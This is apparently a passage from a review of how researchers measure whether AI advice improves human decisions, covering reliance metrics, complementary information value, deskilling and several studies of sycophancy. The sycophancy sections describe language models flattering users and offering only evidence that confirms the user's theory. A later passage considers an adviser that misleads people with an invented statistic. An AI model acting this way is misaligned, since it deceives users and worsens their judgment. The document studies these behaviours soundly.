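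The only safe form of collaboration puts one party in charge and lets the other overrule it only when that other party is completely certain. If a calibrated AI puts the probability of illness at 100 percent, every such patient is ill, whatever the doctor thinks. At 95 percent, the AI could be wrong every time the doctor disagrees, because those cases may be exactly the 5 percent that are errors. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to sports in which officials leave clear-cut line or offside calls to a machine.

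The theorem rules out a guarantee of complementarity, but clinic B shows that it remains possible. A pair can do well if their errors are independent, as the confirmation tree formula assumed, or if someone has learned from past cases whom to trust on which kind of question. Real doctors can also look at the patient, which the theorem's fixed rule can't do.

The result also depends on judging performance by the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, which the Brier score uses, averaging the two probabilities never scores worse than the weaker of the two parties. At clinic A, the average gives the disputed patients a 55 percent chance of being ill, so it leads to the same 35 wrong answers as before. That is more mistakes than the doctor or the AI would make alone, but the averaged probabilities are more accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.173 compared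 with 0.185 for each of them.

### When the person only copies

A pair can score well even if the person contributes nothing. In the imaginary case with three advisers, someone who copied every answer from adviser X would get 90 questions right. That is 30 more than they get alone and better than any result in the table.

A person who always copies the AI scores exactly what the AI scores, so comparing the human-AI pair with the AI alone would expose the copying. Researchers often leave that comparison out. Of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* that compared the pair with the human alone, only 54 also allowed a comparison with the AI alone.

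Even complementarity can come mostly from copying. Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed 65,840 answers from an earlier study in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's advice with an explanation, but could not reply to the AI. On average, people with the AI did better than people alone and better than the AI alone. Almost all the gain came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who answered without it. A less reliable AI would therefore have lowered their average.

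The people who could converse with a language model, by contrast, improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they can't have been merely copying its answers. An average over all questions would look good in both studies. A tester can tell the two cases apart by separately scoring the questions that the AI gets wrong, although a very accurate AI will leave few of them to score.

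## The case for judging what the advice adds to what the person knows

A score for the person and the AI together depends on both how much the advice could add and how well the person used it. If a doctor with an AI does no better than the doctor alone, the advice may have contained nothing new, or the doctor may have ignored something useful. The first problem calls for a different AI, and the second for better training or a clearer display. Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman separate these problems using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They compare how well an ideal reasoner could do using only the person's answers with how well it could do using the advice too.

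### Two advisers for the same person

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. AI P is right on the same 70 and on 10 others. AI Q is right on only 70, but 28 of those are among the 30 the person missed. Assume that a "yes" is always as reliable as a "no".

| | With AI P | With AI Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 42 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 28 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 28 |
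| Both wrong | 20 | 2 |

An ideal reasoner knows these totals but not which question belongs in which row. With P, the reasoner sides with the AI whenever it disagrees with the person and gets 80 right, so P adds 10. The person and Q disagree on 56 questions, and each is right on 28 of them. Both are right on another 42, so following either one gives 42 + 28 = 70. Q therefore adds nothing, even though at least one of them is right on 98 of the 100 questions.

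Q becomes useful if the reasoner has a way to tell which side to trust when they disagree. Suppose Q comes with a confidence score that picks the right side in 75 percent of the 56 disagreements. The reasoner then gets 42 of those questions right, plus the 42 on which both sides are right, for a total of 84. Q now adds 14, more than P does. Peng and colleagues proved that good calibration alone would not be enough for this, so the score has to be informative about the disagreements in particular.

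What an adviser adds also depends on how one measures success. Someone who knows only the person's answers should be 70 percent sure of each, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. If they also see Q's answers, but no confidence score, they can be 95 percent sure when the person and Q agree and 50 percent sure when the two differ. That lowers the Brier score to 0.159, close to the 0.156 achieved with P. Q leaves the number of right answers unchanged, but it shows which answers are doubtful, which helps anyone who can get a second opinion.

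### The rational baseline and the rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues use the ideal reasoner to build a scale for scoring experiments. At the bottom is the rational baseline, the expected payoff from always following the same side, whichever is better on average. At the top is the rational benchmark, the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who chooses between the two answers case by case. This reasoner sees what the participant could see and knows how often each combination of clues goes with each outcome, but can't see the outcome itself. The distance between the two is the most that combining human and AI can gain:

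Δ = rational benchmark − rational baseline

With P, the baseline and the benchmark are both 80, so Δ is zero. P adds 10 right answers to the person's 70, but the person adds none to P's, so nobody could achieve complementarity with this pair. With Q and its confidence score, the baseline is 70 and the benchmark is 84, so Δ is 14.

The scale also defines the correct reliance level, the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, as the ideal reasoner's level. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than that, and under-reliance means following it less often.

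The looser definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, so it can classify even an ideal reasoner's choices as errors of reliance. Suppose Q's confidence score favors Q in 28 of the disagreements and the person in the other 28. The ideal reasoner follows Q in the first 28 and is wrong seven times, then rejects Q in the other 28 and is wrong seven times again. Under the looser definition, these would count as seven cases of over-reliance and seven of under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could do better.

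### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

Suppose a real person follows Q in 36 of the 56 disagreements, and Q is right in 20 of those 36. In the other 20 disagreements, the person keeps their own answer and is right in 12. Their total score is 42 + 20 + 12 = 74, ten points below the benchmark.

Part of that loss comes from following Q too often. Someone who had to follow it 36 times would do best to choose the 28 disagreements in which the confidence score favors Q, plus eight others. On average they would get 80 questions right. Guo and colleagues use this intermediate figure to divide the loss in two:

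reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ Δ

The reliance loss here is 4 ÷ 14, or 29 percent of what the combination could have gained. The discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, is 6 ÷ 14, or 43 percent. Persuading this person to follow Q less often could recover at most four points. To recover the other six, the person would have to get better at recognizing when Q is right.

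Measuring the loss in payoff has another advantage when the person and the AI are both guessing. Every reliance level then gives the same result, so a person whose level is far from the ideal has lost nothing. But the method assumes that people end up with one of the two answers, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where people often compromise.

### What the split showed in earlier experiments

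Guo and colleagues applied the scale to data from three published experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. The benchmark was barely above the baseline because the participants' own answers added so little to the AI's. The experiment could hardly have produced complementarity, however well people had behaved. Participants made better decisions when told how accurate the AI was than when shown which words had influenced it. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, and the first group's advantage came from lower discrimination loss.

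Gagan Bansal's team had given participants questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve results further, and the team suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. On the new scale, people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved almost nothing.

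In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. The original analysis showed no clear difference between the two groups' scores. Guo and colleagues found that the groups' attainable scores differed, and that people who answered first did better relative to what was attainable. Those people had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss.

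These results depend on estimating what an ideal reasoner would have done, which is difficult when every case is a unique text. A model fitted to all the data can memorize the answers and make the ideal reasoner look perfect. Guo and colleagues treat that result as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check the estimate on held-out cases. Their main figures use the upper limit, which tends to exaggerate how much people missed, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

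### Complementary information value

The scale describes how well people used the advice they received. To measure what a piece of advice could add before anyone receives it, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define its complementary information value:

complementary information value = R(human decisions plus signal) − R(human decisions)

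R is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees what is in the brackets. The signal can be an AI's prediction, a laboratory result or any other fact about the case. An irrelevant signal adds nothing to R, and one that people have already used adds little, because information they use should show up in their decisions.

The second term is usually higher than the person's own score, because an ideal reasoner can correct for habits such as overconfidence. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the best adjustment of people's forecasts for 43 social science experiments, made without any AI, halved their squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. A comparison with the raw forecasts could credit an adviser with an improvement that required no new information.

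Guo and colleagues estimate the value from past cases in four steps:

1. Collect the person's unaided decision, the signal and the outcome for each case.
2. Train one model to predict the outcome from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the signal.
3. Convert each predicted probability into the action with the highest expected payoff.
4. Subtract the average payoff of the first model's actions from that of the second's.

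This method doesn't require giving anyone advice, so a developer can compare many AI systems using one set of unaided decisions. But the estimate depends on the quality of the models in step 2, which need well-calibrated probabilities and a test on cases they were not trained on. For one set of chest X-rays, three standard kinds of model gave estimates of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the value of the same information, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is also an average over many cases, so scoring a single disagreement requires a different method.

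The task on those X-rays was to detect heart problems that blood tests had confirmed. Each of five AI models added at least 20 percent of the total available information to what the radiologists' reports contained. The reports also contained information that the models lacked. Doctors may disagree about how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, so Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with many thresholds for acting. The same model ranked first at every threshold.

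An adviser's value to a person can be much greater than its value alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. If only one assessment is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both are positive, it is 83 percent. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50 percent, neither assessment alone would lead to treatment, but two positive assessments would.

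### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested whether complementary information value predicts which AI helps people more. They recruited 421 people online to estimate the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person estimated 12 prices from six facts about each house, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Four facts were easy to interpret, such as living area and year of construction. The researchers relabeled the other two, year of remodeling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so people could make little use of them.

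One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. The six-fact AI still had much more complementary information. It could reduce the average error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own estimates, compared with 2.0 for the four-fact AI.

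Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a SHAP explanation, which divides a prediction among its inputs and here showed how many dollars each fact had added or subtracted. The rest saw the SHAP explanation with certain facts highlighted by a new method, ILIV-SHAP. This method measures how much each fact contributes to the prediction's usefulness to someone who already has the human estimate, rather than how much the fact changes the prediction. The researchers calculated this using estimates they had collected earlier from other people.

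| Reduction in average error, in percentage points | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-fact AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-fact AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-fact AI, the highlighting reduced people's error by about one percentage point more than SHAP alone or no explanation did, and both differences were statistically significant. With the four-fact AI, people who saw the highlighting improved less than the others. All the reductions are larger than 4.6 and 2.0 points, presumably because they are measured from people's raw estimates, which an ideal reasoner could have improved without an AI.

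The evidence that the measure identifies the more helpful AI is weaker. Averaged over the three conditions, the six-fact AI reduced error by 6.24 points and the four-fact AI by 5.96, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.555). Without the highlighting, the four-fact AI helped slightly more. The six-fact AI had more to add, but people seem to have benefited from this only when the display highlighted it. The researchers also built the task so that an AI would have something to add, and they say the method still needs testing in real use.

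### When even an ideal reasoner could not have known

Researchers can also use the ideal reasoner to check whether an experiment gave participants enough information to find the best choice. Many studies conclude that people trust AI too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if an ideal reasoner could have found the best choice from the information participants received.

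They describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. An AI predicts which flights will be delayed, and participants know that it is right 80 percent of the time and that each mistake will cost them 50 cents. They also see a number labeled only as the AI's confidence. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or whether their earlier choices were right. The researchers find that people who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and they call this over-reliance.

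The missing delay rate matters because it affects whether participants should heed a warning. Suppose, ignoring the AI's confidence, that it is right about 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If 50 out of 100 flights will be late, it issues 50 warnings and 40 are correct, so participants should heed them. If only 10 will be late, it issues eight correct warnings and 18 false ones, so participants should book anyway. Participants can't tell which situation they are in, so following a false warning is not evidence of bias.

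Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Four others did not report enough detail to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one they used to pay them. Newer studies may be better designed.

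When participants have enough information, researchers can start to locate their mistakes. In the flight study, people might begin with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise their beliefs too much or too little, or make a booking that doesn't fit their beliefs. Each mistake calls for a different remedy, but someone who misunderstood the task could appear to be making any of them.

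Hullman and colleagues argue that a study relying on participants' own knowledge, such as frequent travelers' fair idea of how often flights are late, would partly test whether people's beliefs happen to match the researchers' dataset. They recommend collecting people's unaided answers and including them in the analysis, as Guo and colleagues do.

The critique weakens the common explanation that human-AI pairs fall short because people use AI irrationally, since many participants had no way of knowing when to follow its advice. It doesn't undermine the averages in the meta-analysis of joint decisions, because a randomized experiment can still show that an AI raised or lowered people's accuracy, whatever they knew.

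### What people take from the advice

Complementary information value measures what advice could add, and people may take much less from it. Amin and colleagues prove that for squared error and some related measures, the gain over the best use of the person's own information is

actual gain = complementary information value − penalty for misuse

With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's final estimate and the ideal reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the information value, the advice makes the person's judgment worse.

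Suppose half the patients at a clinic are ill, and a doctor who has read a patient's scan is rightly 80 percent sure that the patient is ill. An AI that relies on the same features of the scan also says 80 percent. Its advice adds nothing, so the doctor should stay at 80 percent. A doctor who mistakes the advice for independent evidence, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect, would move to 94 percent. The expected Brier score would then rise from 0.16 to 0.18, because the information value is 0 and the penalty is 0.02.

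The ideal reasoner also knows how reliable the AI is, while someone using a new model or trying a new task does not. Byun and Wilder consider a cautious person who knows only that the AI's estimates have some minimum connection with the truth. This person can guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as their own. If they do, the person can guarantee one only when the AI is informative enough, and their own judgment noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error.

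Byun and Wilder found that people and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, tended to make the same errors. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, on a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions, and 0.22 on the social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation on the experiments to −0.34. Cautiously combining its forecasts with the human ones then gave about 6 percent less error than the best use of the human forecasts alone. This was the only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task in which the correlation changed from positive to negative.

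Data on real users show that much of the available value can go unused. Guo and colleagues analyzed an earlier dataset in which 1,088 people gave their confidence in yes-or-no answers before and after seeing an AI's confidence.

| Task | Reduction in squared error the AI made possible | Reduction people achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
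| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

People achieved roughly 12 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that the information value predicts the improvement, but there were only four tasks and the match is loose. The AI had the most to add on the art task and helped most there. On the cities task, it had less to add than on the census task but helped more than twice as much.

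In a study of deepfake videos with 5,524 participants, people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent of the available information, and the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent. After people saw those predictions, their judgments contained only about 30 percent, so most of what the AI could have added did not reach their final answers.

The measure can also miss real benefits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can still help a person who has overlooked something in the case, so the paper also measures an explanation's behavioral value, the difference it makes to people's performance in an experiment. In the hotel-review data, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy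 by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by about seven. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the information in the explanation.

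## Rewarding disagreement that improves the answer

An adviser that always agrees with the person, or always disagrees, has no complementary information value, because anyone who knows the person's answer can predict the advice. Suppose a person gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone. An adviser that always agrees is also right 70 times, but it can't correct any of the 30 mistakes. One that always disagrees contradicts all 30 mistakes and all 70 right answers. If the person gives in to three in ten of these contradictions, regardless of which are correct, they gain nine right answers, lose 21 and end up with 58.

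The aim is to reward useful disagreement, which is advice that differs from the person's view and moves them toward a better answer. Rewarding all disagreement would favor contrarians, just as rewarding agreement would favor flatterers.

### Evidence chosen to agree

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Agreement can make people more confident in a wrong answer even when it leaves the answer unchanged. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that this can happen even to a perfectly rational person if a chatbot offers only examples that fit the person's theory and the person assumes they are a fair sample.

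They tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two." Suppose 1,000 sequences fit the true rule and only ten of those fit the narrow one. An agreeable chatbot offers 8-10-12. If sequences were drawn at random from those that fit the rule, this one would have a 1-in-10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1-in-1,000 chance under the true one. Someone who assumes it was drawn that way, and who had thought the two rules equally likely, should now be 99 percent sure of the wrong one. A random pick from the 1,000 would have broken the narrow rule 99 times out of 100.

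In the experiment, 557 people each saw three sequences. After every sequence, they stated a theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The later sequences came from GPT-5.1, which the researchers set up in different ways.

| How the AI chose the sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
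| To contradict the person's theory | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's theory | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to agree. Sequences chosen to contradict the person's theory did only half as well as random sequences, which ignored the theory. This is probably because random sequences show the full range of what a rule allows, while a counterexample only rules out one guess. The random group's lead may be somewhat overstated, since 16 percent of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming sequences. The difference between contradicting and confirming sequences could be due to chance.

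### Sycophantic advice on real decisions

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. With invented conflicts, the differences were 2.04 and 1.45 points. These results compare two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether either was worse than no AI, and nobody knows who was actually in the right.

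Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much tax someone owes or how much money to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The AI was sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, and 82 percent expected such an AI to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

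The AI brought people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed the AI to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent, and people's choices no longer moved detectably closer together.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. The AI also raised many points against the person's leaning, and choices moved closer together when such points made up a larger share of what it said. In the number puzzle, the chatbot controlled all the new evidence and could leave out everything that didn't fit. A sycophantic adviser can apparently still help if enough of what it offers departs from the user's view. However, the accuracy result covers only the tasks with correct answers, and two people who move closer together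 on how much to give away haven't necessarily made better choices.

Users' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring these effects. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of personal dilemmas, most users who had a choice picked the sycophantic AI because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) separates how much people like an assistant from what they think or write after using it.

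### AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a group's favored option to make the group consider others. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave GPT-5 this role, among others, in 92 three-person groups that had to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the other two lacked, and these pointed each member to a different candidate, so a group could find the best one only by pooling what it knew. GPT-5 wasn't told who was best. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. After each message it rated how helpful each of these actions would be, and it intervened only if the highest rating passed 70 out of 100.

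All three members chose the best candidate in 57 percent of these groups, compared with 33 percent of 46 groups without the AI. Every group with the AI could receive all three kinds of help, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. An early consensus could also easily be wrong in this task. Challenging a group that already has the right answer is less likely to help and more likely to lead it to a worse one.

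Challenges also take effort to answer. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves a group's decisions, while constant challenge overloads people and makes decisions worse. This fits what participants in the study described. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing, while another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision stayed the same. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer, one that analyzed the options and one that played devil's advocate. Each had strengths and weaknesses, but the analyzer looked preferable when the AI was not very accurate.

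A devil's advocate can raise objections that other people already hold. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that lets a low-ranking group member privately send a counterargument to the AI, which then includes it in its own contribution without revealing who sent it.

Disagreement may also help more when advisers are free to concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI advisers with different answers discuss hard exam questions in front of a weaker AI judge. In one version, each adviser had to defend its first answer to the end. In the other, the advisers looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge was right 49.2 percent of the time when positions were fixed and 62.1 percent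 when the advisers could concede. However, advisers who can concede may also agree on a wrong answer, and the method assumes that they are honest. People might also respond differently from the AI judges.

### Switching and keeping

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate people's responses to helpful and harmful contradictions. They use two rates:

switch rate = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

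keep rate = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

The paper calls the switch rate relative AI reliance and the keep rate relative self-reliance. On yes-or-no questions, the switch rate is the hit rate from the confirmation tree analysis, and the keep rate is 100 percent minus the false alarm rate. So if the two rates add up to more than 100 percent, people can tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

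Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They chose the reviews so that the AI judged exactly half of them correctly. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Switch rate | Keep rate | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
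| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw only the advice followed it 30 percent of the time when it was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, so they were mostly reluctant to change their answers. The paper instead takes the keep rate of 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. People who also saw the highlighted words followed right advice 39 percent of the time and wrong advice 31 percent, which suggests they could tell the two apart slightly. The rise in the switch rate was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

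Reporting both rates can reveal a trade-off that an average would hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised the switch rate but lowered the keep rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be chance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that showing people evidence without a verdict helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

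The two rates leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because if the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The rates therefore measure how well people handle disagreement, not how often the AI usefully disagrees. An AI that caught one obvious mistake in 100 questions and otherwise agreed could have a perfect switch rate.

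### Scoring the change in a forecast

Counting only switches from one answer to another also misses changes in confidence. A rule from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can capture them. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson describes a market in which people take turns revising a shared forecast. Each person earns the score of their new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so anyone who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing.

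A tester can score advice in the same way, by comparing the person's forecast before and after it. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the improvement is

advice score = (forecast before − outcome)² − (forecast after − outcome)²

Suppose a person thinks an event has a 0.6 chance of happening and moves to 0.8 on an adviser's word. If the event happens, the advice score is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If it doesn't, the score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The average result depends on the true chance of the event:

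- If the true chance is 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = +0.04.
- If the true chance is 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.28 = −0.04.

The adviser disagreed by the same amount in both cases, but it corrected a mistake in the first and talked the person out of a sound forecast in the second. Advice gains on average only if it leaves the person closer to the true chance than before, so the break-even point is 0.7, halfway between the two forecasts. A contrarian who pushes people away from sound forecasts will therefore lose over many cases.

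Hanson's preferred version uses logarithms. If the event happens, the score is b × log(forecast after ÷ forecast before), where b sets the stakes. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the person's probabilities that it wouldn't. This version penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. For an event that never happens, the penalty for moving someone from 0.6 to 0.8 is 0.28 under the Brier version and 0.69 under the logarithmic version, with natural logarithms and b set to 1. For moving them to 0.99, the penalties are 0.62 and 3.69.

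The rule also works with several advisers. If one moves the person from 0.6 to 0.7 and another from 0.7 to 0.8, and the event happens, they score 0.07 and 0.05, which add up to the same 0.12. An adviser who only repeats what the person has already taken into account scores nothing. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out, this avoids rewarding the same information twice. But two advisers with identical evidence would receive very different scores depending on who goes first.

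In Hanson's market, a trader sets the new forecast directly and does best by entering their honest belief, whereas an adviser can only influence what the person enters. Scoring advisers this way can reward exaggeration when people give advice too little weight. Suppose the true chance is 0.8, and the person starts at 0.6 and always moves halfway to the advice. An honest adviser says 0.8, which moves the person to 0.7 and gives an expected score of 0.03. An adviser who claims to be certain moves the person to 0.8, for an expected score of 0.04.

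### Weighting a disagreement by what it predicts

Nobody can calculate the change in score until the outcome is known, so someone deciding today which disagreements with an AI deserve attention needs another guide. The size of the disagreement is a poor guide. If an AI rates every paper two points higher than a human expert would, the two always disagree, but asking the expert adds nothing, because anyone could subtract two points from the AI's rating.

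Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out what to ask instead. In their setting the human corrects the AI. An AI rates a paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a rule picks the few on which to ask a human reviewer. In the simplest version, the value of asking about one aspect is

value = (effect on the final score)² × (variance in the human judgment that the AI's ratings don't predict)

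Suppose the human's rating of an aspect is equally likely to be one point above or one point below the AI's, so the variance is 1. If each point changes the paper's final score by half a point, asking the human about that aspect reduces that score's average squared error by 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. For the AI that is always two points too generous, the disagreement is twice as large, but asking has no value because the gap is predictable and the unpredicted variance is zero.

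Tan and colleagues used existing reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference to test several rules for choosing which aspects of a paper humans should judge. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. The average error was about 0.70 points with GPT-5-mini's ratings alone and 0.481 with human judgments on all ten aspects. It was 0.475 when they added human judgments on only three aspects, chosen by the formula, to the AI's ratings. When the rule could pick only two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than choosing by the formula. Choosing only by the effect on the final score was often worse than choosing at random.

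These figures are probably too favorable, because a language model extracted the human judgments from the same reviews that supplied the final scores. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave about 89 to 95 percent of the improvement from using all ten. The formula always picked the same three aspects (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have worked just as well.

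The formula never selected ethics. At most 4 percent of the reviews discussed ethics, so it explained very little of the variation in scores. A rule based on average predictive value can miss rare but serious disagreements. Tan and colleagues recommend that humans always assess aspects like ethics, whatever the formula selects.

### What the change score gets wrong

An adviser's score depends on whom it advises. Suppose advice raises a person's probability for an event to 0.8, and the event happens. If the person started at 0.75, the adviser earns 0.0225. If they started at 0.3, it earns 0.45, which is 20 times as much for the same advice. An adviser to novices can therefore outscore a better adviser to experts. To compare two advisers fairly, a tester has to assign similar people and questions to each, preferably at random.

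Like an accuracy score, the change score needs known outcomes, and many of them. Even if the correct probability is 0.8, moving someone from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the score one time in five. It would take about 64 independent cases of this kind for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

If a person's forecast of 0.8 is correct, an adviser who checks it carefully and agrees gets a change score of zero, the same as one who says nothing. The person may still have benefited, for instance by not paying for another opinion. This problem is worse for the switch and keep rates, which exclude all agreement. The change score does credit the adviser when independent confirmation rightly raises someone's forecast from 0.8 to 0.9.

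Finally, the score can reward an adviser for misleading someone into a more accurate forecast. If the event happens, an adviser who moves a person from 0.6 to 0.8 with an invented statistic gets the same 0.12 as one who uses sound evidence. The forecast has improved, but the person now believes a false statistic and may use it in their next decision. People may be especially unlikely to notice the invented statistic when they like the conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research which found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less.

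## The case for judging how people perform afterwards without the AI

Someone who reached a good forecast by relying on an invented statistic may do worse on the next question, when they have to answer it alone. Some researchers would therefore judge an adviser much as one might judge a teacher, by how well people perform on their own after the help has stopped.

That score needs a comparison, because people also improve by practising alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) builds one into its definition of the "skilling effect":

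skilling effect = unaided performance after using the AI − unaided performance at the same time had the person never used it

If researchers randomly assign who gets the AI, they can treat a later difference in how well the groups perform without it as the AI's effect. A negative effect suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests upskilling. Deskilling here includes learning that never happened, so the effect can be negative even for people who improved while using the AI, if they would have improved more without it.

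### A few minutes with an AI that gives answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people online. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar and others worked alone. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. Later in the session, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

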